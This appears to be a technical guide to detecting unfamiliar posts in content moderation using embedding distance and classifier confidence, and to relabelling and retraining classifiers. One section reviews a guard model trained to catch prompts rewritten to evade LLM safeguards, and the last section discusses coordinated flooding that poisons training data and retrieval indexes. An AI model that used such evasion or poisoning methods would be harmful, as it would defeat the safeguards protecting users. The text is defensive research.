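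Reviewers' time is the practical limit for most teams. If reviewers can read 1,400 alarms a day on a site with a million daily posts, the team can start with a threshold that 0.14% of recent posts exceed. The team should then test that threshold on held-out terms and harms to see how much new abuse it misses.

### Measuring a whole batch

Some new language slightly increases the distance of many posts from the labelled examples, but not enough for any single post to set off an alarm. A team can detect this by counting how many posts in a batch have a p-value of at most 0.05. Among 10,000 familiar posts, the expected count is 500, with a standard deviation of about 22, so a count of 600 looks like clear evidence of a shift.

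With only 999 held-out posts, a count of 600 isn't strong evidence, because the held-out set has its own random error. This error shifts every p-value in the batch in the same direction and can easily change the count by 70. With 99,999 held-out posts, the error shrinks to about 7, and 600 is strong evidence.

Bates and colleagues found the same problem in Fisher's test, a common way to combine p-values. When the batch is three times as large as the held-out set, a test designed to raise a false alarm 5% of the time does so 20.5% of the time. As the batch grows further, the rate approaches 50%. They give a corrected threshold for the test, and a larger held-out set also reduces the error.

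A rise in distances, like a change in a word's meaning, is easier to detect within one community. If 1,000 new abusive posts are spread among a million posts, and 95% of the new ones have a p-value of at most 0.05, the share of all posts with p-values that low rises only from 5% to 5.09%. Ordinary drift could hide a change that small. But if 100 of the new abusive posts appear among 2,000 posts in a single forum, the forum's share rises to 9.5%.

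A second method is to train a simple classifier to tell recent posts from the abuse classifier's training posts by their embeddings. If it succeeds on held-out posts, the two groups differ. *Hybrid Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Text Classification in Ambiguous Tasks* (Vazhentsev, Kuzmin and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to the training and test sets of several toxicity datasets. The simple classifier's F1 was close to zero on ParaDetox and ToxiGen but 0.69 on Jigsaw, so the Jigsaw test comments differed noticeably from the training comments.

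Neither method is enough to decide what to do with a single post, or to distinguish a wave of abuse from a harmless event such as a football tournament. A rise in one community is a reason to have people read a sample of its recent posts, including posts below the alarm threshold.

### Unfamiliar posts and wrong answers

Reviewers' time is partly wasted if the classifier would have labelled the flagged posts correctly, as it can with harmless slang that sets off an alarm. The classifier can also mislabel a contested post without setting off an alarm.

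Experiments on images show that a large distance from the training examples can help predict misclassification on one kind of new input and barely help on another. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, trained networks on simulated radar images with heavy added noise, then tested them on clean ones. For one network, nearest-neighbour distance flagged 66.2% of the clean images as unfamiliar, but the network correctly classified 98.2% of the flagged images and 98.9% of the rest. On real radar images, the same network correctly classified only 52.2% of the flagged images and 76.3% of the rest.

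Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024), in *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, compared distance with the network's confidence. They trained networks on skin photographs without rulers and tested them on photographs that included one. For one network, Mahalanobis distance detected the photographs with rulers with an AUROC of 0.77, while confidence did no better than chance (0.49). Confidence was slightly better at detecting wrong diagnoses (0.64 against 0.62), and its lead was larger on ultrasound images with unfamiliar annotations (0.66 against 0.53).

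Distance is an equally poor guide to disagreement between people. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, found that a Mahalanobis detector's scores had no correlation with how much human annotators disagreed about a picture. The detector was the best of 18 methods at recognising corrupted ImageNet pictures, but the researchers had tuned it on corruptions of the same severity, and its lead vanished on stronger ones.

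### Distance against confidence on toxic posts

Vazhentsev and colleagues compared distance with confidence on toxicity data, using classifiers that are now old. They used *abstention*, in which the system sends the posts it is least certain about to people instead of deciding on them itself. To compare ways of choosing those posts, they drew a *risk–coverage curve*, which shows the total error on the posts the system keeps as it keeps more of them. A smaller area under the curve is better because it means the system sent its mistakes to people first. The areas depend on the size of the dataset, so they are comparable only within a row.

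| Dataset, with a BERT classifier | Confidence | Mahalanobis | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaDetox | 21.83 | 10.39 | 9.71 |
| ToxiGen | 76.36 | 74.49 | 74.33 |
| Jigsaw | 72.88 | 93.96 | 70.53 |
| Twitter | 896.71 | 932.50 | 896.30 |
| ImplicitHate | 441.35 | 426.26 | 416.24 |

Distance cut the area by more than half on ParaDetox but did much worse than confidence on Jigsaw. Confidence also did better on the Twitter data, whose test set the researchers built from tweets that annotators disagreed about. Most errors there probably come from contested cases, which distance can't detect.

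Which signal works better can depend on the model. With ELECTRA, a network about the same size as BERT, Mahalanobis distance did better than confidence on Jigsaw (100.99 against 112.12, where lower is better), although the gap was smaller than the usual variation between training runs. A team has to measure both signals on its own classifier, because it can't look up which is better for its kind of data.

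### The hybrid score

The hybrid score in the last column uses ranks, because distances and probabilities are on different scales. The system ranks posts from most to least certain, once by distance and once by confidence, and then treats them in one of three ways:

1. If a post is close to the training data and the classifier is reasonably sure, its score is its confidence rank among the close posts only, which keeps the score low.
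2. If a post is close but the classifier is very unsure, its score is its confidence rank among all posts.
3. If a post is not close, its score is a weighted average of its two ranks among all posts,

$$(1-w)\,R_{\text{distance}} + w\,R_{\text{confidence}}.$$

Vazhentsev and colleagues chose the weight $w$ and the two cutoffs using a fifth of the training data. With BERT, the hybrid had the smallest area on all five toxicity datasets, but its lead over the better single signal was smaller each time than the variation between runs. Its main benefit was avoiding the much worse results that distance alone gave on Jigsaw and confidence alone gave on ParaDetox. It adds less than 5% to the computing time.

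The score suits new abuse less well. Suppose that, out of 1,000 posts, a "frimble" post ranks 900th by distance but only 200th by confidence, because the classifier is highly confident that it is harmless. With $w = 0.5$, it scores 550. A familiar sarcastic remark with a confidence rank of 980 scores 980, so reviewers see it long before the new insult. The classifier's confidence pushes the "frimble" post down the queue, even though high confidence is weak evidence for a post far from the labelled examples.

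The team also tunes $w$ on data similar to the training set, where confidence is most reliable. Vazhentsev and colleagues found that a version of the hybrid gained little over the better single signal on datasets where a classifier could easily tell test posts from training posts. The gain was 11% on ToxiGen, but only 1.8% on Jigsaw and 0.02% on ImplicitHate.

### Later tests of combined scores

Follow-up work supports combining signals, but mostly outside moderation. *Uncertainty-aware abstention in medical diagnosis based on medical texts* (Vazhentsev, Sviridov and colleagues, 2025) tested a revised hybrid on a scale where 0 is as good as choosing texts at random and 1 is ideal. The hybrid scored 0.34 for assigning medical codes, against 0.26 for Mahalanobis distance and 0.25 for confidence. It scored 0.47 for predicting patients' deaths, slightly behind the 0.49 of *Monte Carlo dropout*,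 which runs the classifier several times with random parts switched off and measures how much the answers vary. On one set of texts for detecting anxiety, the hybrid scored −0.16, worse than random, while Mahalanobis distance scored 0.11. Scores on that set varied so much between runs that the ranking could easily be due to chance.

Khallaf and Sharoff (2026), in *To Predict or Not to Predict?*, tested nine methods of estimating a classifier's uncertainty when it separates simple sentences from complex ones in several languages. The classifier's confidence worked well on familiar kinds of text but was less reliable on new kinds and in languages with less data, where Monte Carlo dropout was more reliable. Withholding the least certain 10% of decisions raised the macro F1 from 0.81 to 0.85 on one dataset.

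For large language models, *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that a combined score was better than either of its parts for choosing which answers to withhold. On two datasets, when the models kept 90% of their answers, the combined score raised the accuracy of those answers by more than 1.5 percentage points. This suggests that the principle still applies to newer models, but the experiments did not cover abuse or distance from labelled examples.

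### Reviewing posts when two versions disagree

A system can also look for doubtful decisions by classifying two versions of the same post. Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan (2026) did this in *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* with *code-mixed* text, which combines two languages in one sentence. They generated mixed Tamil and English versions of labelled English posts. Their classifier, trained on the English posts, allowed posts with a hate score below 0.031, flagged those above 0.80 and sent the rest to review.

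The decision changed in 26.5% of the 3,017 pairs. For example, the system allowed "Pacific Islanders are an indigenous racial group" in English but flagged its mixed version as hateful. The researchers then tried having a person review each post whose two versions got different decisions. They compared this with having a person review every post on which the classifier's confidence was below 96.5%.

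| | Hateful posts allowed | Harmless posts flagged | Posts sent to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.0% | 6.9% | 13.8% |
| Code-mixed | 1.1% | 10.4% | 29.7% |
| Code-mixed, review if versions disagree | 0.3% | 4.6% | 35.5% |
| Code-mixed, review if confidence is low | 1.6% | 3.2% | 41.7% |

The disagreement rule more than halved the false flags on code-mixed posts and nearly eliminated missed hate, but required about six more reviews per 100 posts. The confidence rule flagged fewer harmless posts but required more reviews and missed more hate.

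In the experiment, every mixed post came with its English original. A platform would have to translate each post first, and the study doesn't measure the cost or errors this would add. The mixed posts were also machine-generated, and real bilingual users may write differently.

Disagreement could catch an insult such as "frimble" if one version replaced it with a familiar insult. It is unlikely to help with the lanterns post, because a faithful translation would still be about lamps and would get the same harmless label.

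### Who gets the false alarms

A 1% false-alarm rate across a site can hide a much higher rate for some of its users. Suppose a site has a million harmless posts, and 5% of them are in a dialect that the reference set lacks. If 10.5% of the dialect posts and 0.5% of the others set off an alarm, the overall rate is still 1%, but the dialect speakers get 5,250 of the 10,000 alarms. The conformal guarantee doesn't prevent this because it applies to the average across all posts rather than to each group. A small forum with its own harmless jargon would have the same problem.

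There seems to be no published measurement of how often distance-based detectors flag harmless dialect speech, so each platform has to measure it. The existing evidence is mostly indirect. In the Tamil–English study, code-mixing the same content doubled the review rate and raised false flags by half. Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues warn that extra review could fall on communities that mix languages more often, but they didn't measure effects on real users. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) cites research in which abstention widened accuracy gaps between groups, because classifiers are less certain about groups with little training data.

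One remedy is to compute each post's p-value from held-out posts in the same community or language. Every group then has a false-alarm rate of about 1%, provided each has enough held-out posts. But this raises the threshold for dialect posts without making the classifier more accurate on them. Reviewers would therefore see fewer of its mistakes on those posts, including harmless posts it removes and abuse within the community that it misses.

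Separate thresholds are therefore a stopgap while the team labels more posts from the group. Until then, the platform can reduce the harm from false alarms by keeping flagged posts visible while they wait for review. Users lose little that way, but if their posts keep disappearing for a day, they may stop writing in their own dialect. The reviewers should also know the dialect, or they may wrongly remove posts that were flagged by mistake.

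### Where each post should go

Distance and confidence are more useful as separate signals than as one combined score, because they call for different reviewers. A contested post needs someone who knows the rules well, while an unfamiliar one needs someone who knows the community's language. Each kind of post should have its own queue and its own share of the reviewers' time, so that many borderline insults don't crowd out the few posts with new language.

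In the table, a post is "far" if its p-value is below the chosen alarm level. The team uses labelled posts close to the reference set to choose the cutoff for high confidence, setting it where automatic decisions are accurate enough. An unfamiliar post stays visible while it waits for review, unless it shows signs of serious danger, such as a threat to a named person. Reviewers see the labels of neighbours only at distances where the team has found those labels to be reliable.

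| Distance | Confidence | Likely situation | What the platform does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close | High | A familiar post, or coded abuse that looks like one | Applies the automatic decision and sends a small random sample to people who know current codes |
| Close | Low | A contested or borderline post | Sends it to a moderator who knows the rules, with the thread and the closest labelled examples |
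| Far | High | New language or a new harm, with a confident answer that has little support | Withholds the automatic decision and sends the post to somebody who knows the community |
| Far | Low | New language or a new harm that the classifier can't place | Does the same, and puts the post ahead of other unfamiliar posts if the classifier leans towards a serious harm |
| Close, but distances in one community are rising | Any | A gradual change in language, harmless or not | Has people read a sample of that community's recent posts and checks whether the threshold still fits |

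## Updating the labels and the classifier after an alarm

After a moderator removes one "frimble" post, the classifier will still give the next one a low probability of abuse, and the detector will raise another alarm. To stop the repeated alarms, the team has to work out what they have in common, label the posts and change the system without making it worse at detecting older kinds of abuse.

### Grouping and sampling the alarms

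New language usually sets off many alarms at once, so the team should group the flagged posts before anyone reads them. It can do this by clustering their embeddings from a general encoder. These embeddings depend heavily on topic, so "Saw three frimbles at the station" may be far from "Our goalkeeper is a frimble". Grouping the posts a second time, by the unfamiliar words they share, puts these two together. The team should sample separately from posts that fit no group, since a new harm can start with a single post.

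If the team sampled each group in proportion to its size, one popular joke could fill the day's queue. Markov and colleagues made their samples more varied by weighting posts according to the square root of the number that shared the same metadata. If a team has time for 90 reviews, this rule gives alarm groups of 900, 100 and 25 posts 60, 20 and 10 reviews respectively. Sampling in proportion to size would give them about 79, 9 and 2.

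Even if all 60 posts sampled from the largest group are harmless, the group could still contain 40 abusive posts, because a sample of 60 would include none of them about 6% of the time.

Reviewers also need posts that raised no alarm. Some should come at random from the whole site, and others from the same threads as the alarms or from a search for the same word. For example, "You absolute frimble" and the lanterns post may never have set off an alarm.

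### Labelling the posts and changing the policy

The annotators should know the community and see each post's thread. They should label the sampled posts one by one, since a group can be mixed, and decide which of three descriptions fits:

- **Harmless novelty.** The "zindle" post gets the existing label "harmless".
- **Known abuse in new words.** "Frimble" is an insult and the lanterns post calls for violence against a group, so existing labels cover both.
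- **A novel harm.** No existing label fits the threat to publish a fake video.

Before anyone labels more examples of a novel harm, the policy team should define the new category and settle borderline cases, such as a news report about fake videos or a joke between friends who agreed to make one. If annotators can choose only between insults, hate, violence and "harmless", some will label the video threat as violence and others as harmless, and the classifier will learn from contradictory labels.

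The team also has to audit the labels. Simple agreement is a misleading measure here too, because abuse is rare. Markov and colleagues instead audited, for each category, ten posts that annotators had labelled as violations and ten that the model scored above 50%, then computed the F1 of the annotators' labels.

Some newer classifiers can apply a written definition before the team has collected a training set. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) describe a 9-billion-parameter model trained to interpret whatever policy it receives. They report that it matched or exceeded the accuracy of much larger frontier models in seven areas of harm. In *Shieldstral*, Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026) make a similar claim for a 3-billion-parameter model. In *Classification is a RAG problem*, Willats, Pennington and colleagues (2025) describe a system that retrieves the relevant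 passages of the policy for each post, so changing the policy doesn't require retraining.

All three groups evaluated their own systems, but the approach suits the video threat well because a few sentences can define that threat. It suits the lanterns post less well, because the policy would have to explain the coded meaning of "lanterns" as well as ban calls for violence.

### Three ways to use new labels

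Once the team has labelled examples, it can store them for retrieval, train a small detector on them or retrain the main classifier.

| Response | When it takes effect | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add examples to a retrieval index | As soon as the team stores them | Labelling, and a search for every post | Wrong or repetitive examples outvote good ones |
| Train a small detector on a few examples | After a short training run and a test | One more model to maintain | It learns the examples' wording or topic instead of the harm |
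| Retrain the classifier | After training, testing and recalibration | Old and new labelled data, and a full round of tests | It gets worse at finding older abuse |

These responses can follow one another. An index can cover the first days while the team collects enough examples to retrain.

### Adding examples to an index

*Class-RAG*, which passes retrieved examples to a language model, presents this kind of update as an immediate fix and reports that performance improved as the library of examples grew.

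*CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that classifies posts directly from the labels of retrieved examples. The system, built at the Chinese social platform Xiaohongshu, summarises each post while keeping its risky phrases word for word, then finds the 16 most similar cases in a library of 40,000. Each case has its own similarity threshold, and its label counts as a vote only if the new post meets that threshold. If none of the 16 cases is similar enough, the system abstains and sends the post to a person.

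Lu and colleagues tested the system on posts about hostility between men and women, which moderators had sorted into four levels of risk. New exemptions in the policy then changed the labels of 20% of the posts. After the team updated the library, average recall over the four levels fell only from 83.9% to 82.8%. Recall fell from 76.6% to 65.6% for a fine-tuned model, and from 78.6% to 66.1% for a version of Class-RAG, even though its library was also editable. Class-RAG's recall may have fallen because its language model had been fine-tuned and still partly reflected the old policy.

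The update needed no training, but if the changes were spread evenly, about 8,000 of the 40,000 stored cases needed new labels. The test also changed the labels of familiar posts instead of introducing unfamiliar ones. For a new harm, the library would start with few cases, and the team would have few other examples for setting their thresholds.

### Training on a few harmful examples

In 2022, a group at Anthropic tested how much a few examples add to distance. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, mostly describe how to train an AI assistant, but one experiment used distance to reject harmful requests. They had two collections of conversations: in one, crowdworkers asked the assistant for help, and in the other they tried to provoke harmful answers. The detector measured distance from the first collection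 only:

$$S(z) = (z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu) - (z-\mu)^\top \Sigma_{\text{diag}}^{-1}(z-\mu).$$

Here $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the help requests, and $\Sigma_{\text{diag}}$ keeps each number's variance but drops the correlations. The score is high when the numbers in an embedding form an unusual combination, even if each is ordinary by itself. Suppose two numbers each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. A request at $(1,1)$ fits the correlation and scores $1.05 - 2 = -0.95$, while a request at $(1,-1)$ goes against it and scores $20 - 2 = 18$.

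Without any harmful examples, the middle layers of a 52-billion-parameter model gave the best AUROC, about 0.85. Ten harmful examples raised it to 0.94. With ten examples, a 13-million-parameter model reached 0.86, about the same as the 52-billion-parameter model with none.

The gain is large, but the ten examples came from the same collection as the harmful requests in the test, so the experiment shows only that a few examples help a detector find more of the same kind of request. Ten "frimble" posts might help just as much with finding other "frimble" posts and not help at all with finding the video threat. The crowdworkers also had different instructions for the two collections, so some of the distance between the collections may reflect how they wrote.

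Among later systems, *Trust The Typical* uses only safe examples, while others make more use of harmful ones. A team using a large language model can skip training and put the examples in the prompt. *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (Zhang, Zhang and Mi, 2025) reports that a single example or definition can be enough to add a category. Its categories were toxicity, spam and negative sentiment, which a language model can already recognise, so a new harm would be a harder test.

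It helps to take the examples from the platform itself. In a test of distinguishing harmful from harmless text, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 had an F1 of 88.7% on standard datasets but 79.5% on posts from the social network Mastodon. Zhang and colleagues raised the Mastodon score to 87.5% by using Mastodon posts as examples and including the reason for each label. Annotators should therefore record their reasons as they work.

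### Retraining without losing older abuse

When a network trains only on new examples, it can lose the ability to classify old ones, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. Kang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *ContiGuard*, measured this with nine ways of disguising toxic comments, such as misspellings and abbreviations. A classifier trained on all nine together was 85.9% accurate, while one trained on them one at a time was 78.3% accurate after the ninth.

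The paper's own method reached 86.5%. It mixes a few old examples into each new training run (*replay*) and discourages changes to those examples' embeddings. Removing either part lowered the score by less than two points. Removing a language model's explanations of the disguised comments lowered it by 4.5 points, so much of the gain came from better interpretation of the text. Training on each new disguise took about nine minutes with a fifth of the training data. But these comments contained familiar abuse in a new form, and a new harm could take more examples to learn.

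The safest form of replay is to retrain on all the old data, but cost and privacy can rule this out, as Senarath and Purohit (2025) note in *Knowledge-guided Continual Learning for Behavioral Analytics Systems*. They instead keep a fixed number of old examples, divided equally among the kinds of content learned so far. With room for 1,000 examples, each kind's share falls from 200 to 20 as the number of kinds grows from five to 50.

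Senarath and Purohit supplement the stored examples with variants, which they create by replacing words with related ones from Wiktionary, a volunteer-written dictionary that covers a lot of slang. This worked better than ordinary replay in their tests. Wiktionary probably won't include a coded term invented last week, so the team would have to write its own variants.

### AdaptiveGuard

In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) connect a distance alarm directly to further training. Their system screens prompts to language models, not posts on a platform, and its OOD inputs are unsafe prompts rewritten to get past screening. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a 2019 model with 137 million parameters, on 6,905 safe and 12,233 unsafe prompts. The detector raises an alarm if a prompt's Mahalanobis distance to the nearer class centre is above the 99th percentile of the training distances.

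The test set contained 954 ID prompts and 1,050 OOD prompts produced by ten rewriting methods. Yang and colleagues report a recall of 95.5%, a precision of 96.8% and an F1 of 96.1%. But they also say the detector correctly identified 992 OOD prompts, which would be a recall of 94.5%. The reported precision implies about 33 false alarms on the ID prompts, or 3.5%, although only 1% of the training prompts were above the threshold. This gap is typical when the threshold comes from training data.

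The detection rate is high partly because the training data included 17,176 other prompts written to evade safeguards, which taught the network to separate such prompts from ordinary ones. The OOD test set also had no harmless prompts in an unusual form, so the results don't show whether the detector would flag those too.

The researchers updated the guard with *LoRA*, which freezes the original network and trains a small set of added parameters. They trained it on one detected prompt at a time and tested it on 50 others rewritten by the same method. The guard reached its best blocking rate after a median of two updates, though the slowest method took 38. Each update took 0.6 seconds. The researchers also trained a single guard on all ten methods in turn, and it blocked every test prompt. However, they tested each method right after training on it, so we don't know whether the guard still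 blocked prompts from the first method after training on the tenth.

On the ID prompts, the median F1 after the updates was 85% with LoRA and 80% when Yang and colleagues retrained the whole network. Since 640 of the 954 prompts are unsafe, a guard that blocked everything would have an F1 of 80.3% on the unsafe class. If they calculated F1 this way, the fully retrained guard may have been blocking almost every safe prompt. The updates contained only unsafe examples, which could easily have this effect. A team should therefore mix harmless posts into every update and report false flags on them separately.

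Every prompt in these updates was known to be unsafe, but a platform can't assume that everything that triggers an alarm is abusive. If it trained the classifier on every alarm as an example of abuse, the classifier would soon learn to treat harmless new words such as "zindle" as insults.

### Adding posts that the classifier has not learned from

After a week of "frimble" alarms, a team might add the posts to the reference set so that the detector stops reporting them. Suppose the detector measures the distance to the fifth-nearest example, and a new "frimble" post is at 0.8. Once five such posts are in the set, the next one may be at 0.1, which is too close to trigger an alarm. The classifier hasn't changed and may still give the post a 2% probability of abuse, but the platform now acts on that probability automatically. Labelling the posts before adding them doesn't change this if the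 classifier isn't retrained on the labels.

The team should instead leave the reference set unchanged until the next training run and keep newly labelled posts in a second index. If a post is far from the reference set but close to several entries in the second index, the system can use those entries' labels, provided that labels at that distance have proved reliable. Once moderators have labelled enough posts with "zindle", such posts stop reaching reviewers, and the system doesn't have to rely on the classifier's output for them.

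The index works for the video threat only after the policy has a category for it. The lanterns post needs more care, because the index could also apply its abusive label to complaints about real street lamps. Lu and colleagues set a higher similarity threshold for cases with subtle cues. This helps when the wording differs, but it can't separate two posts with identical wording. When a new post matches a coded one, a reviewer should therefore see the new post and the threads both posts came from.

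### Measuring with an outdated embedding

Retraining changes where the classifier places every post, including posts whose labels stay the same. Suppose the old classifier placed the "zindle" post at $(1,0)$ and the new one places it at $(0,1)$. If the reference set still holds the old embedding, the post is at distance $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ from its own stored copy and sets off an alarm, even though the classifier has trained on it. A new insult can also fail to set off an alarm because it happens to land near the outdated position of a harmless post. Discouraging changes to the embeddings, as Kang and colleagues do, should reduce the problem but won't remove it.

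After each training run, the team should therefore:

1. Compute new embeddings for all the posts the new classifier trained on, and build the reference set from them.
2. Recompute the class centres and the covariance if it uses Mahalanobis distance, with a centre for any new category.
3. Measure the distances of recent held-out posts again, reset the alarm threshold and repeat the test of label agreement by distance.

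If the team also measures distances with a general encoder that hasn't changed, the old embeddings from that encoder remain valid. But the reference set now has more posts, so typical distances are shorter and the old threshold may be too high. Yang and colleagues didn't measure OOD detection again after their updates, so their results don't show how well a distance detector works after retraining.

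### Checking for forgetting

The team needs a fixed set of older posts that it never trains on, with enough examples of every category, language and community. It should run the old and new classifiers on these posts and count the posts that only one of them classifies correctly. Suppose that, out of 1,000 posts, the new classifier gets 40 wrong that the old one got right, and 25 right that the old one got wrong. If the two were equally good, the difference between these counts would have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{65} \approx 8$, so a difference of 15 is only weak evidence of forgetting.

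The changes can be clearer within each category. If 12 of the 40 new errors are blackmail posts, and none of the 25 improvements are, the classifier has almost certainly got worse at finding blackmail. The team can then add more blackmail examples to the training mix and retrain the classifier before releasing the new version.

When the policy has changed, the team must update the labels in the test set before testing the new classifier. Otherwise, a classifier that correctly applies the new policy will seem to have lost what it learned from the old labels. The test set should also include harmless posts with recent slang, to check whether the classifier now treats every unfamiliar word as abuse.

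### Checking for deliberate flooding

People who know that a platform learns from new posts may try to influence what it learns. A coordinated group could post the same phrase many times in harmless contexts, so that later abuse containing it looks familiar or has mostly harmless neighbours. Lu and colleagues warn that many nearly identical cases can overwhelm a vote.

Removing near-duplicates is the first defence. The team can also limit how many examples each update takes from one account, thread or group of linked accounts, and hold back any sudden surge of similar posts until a person has checked its source. User reports need the same limits because a group can coordinate false reports.

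Before an update goes live, the team should run a fixed set of known abusive posts through the system with and without the new examples. If several posts no longer raise alarms or gain harmless neighbours, a reviewer should read the new examples that caused the change. Storing each example's source and the date it was added lets the team remove a bad batch later. If the classifier has already trained on that batch, the team also has to restore the previous version or retrain without the batch.

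The usual checks for labelling errors may miss a mislabelled post that has been copied many times. Markov and colleagues split their training data in half, trained a model on each half and looked for labels in the other half that differed from that model's predictions. This finds isolated mistakes, but the copies would probably end up in both halves, and both models would then learn the wrong label.
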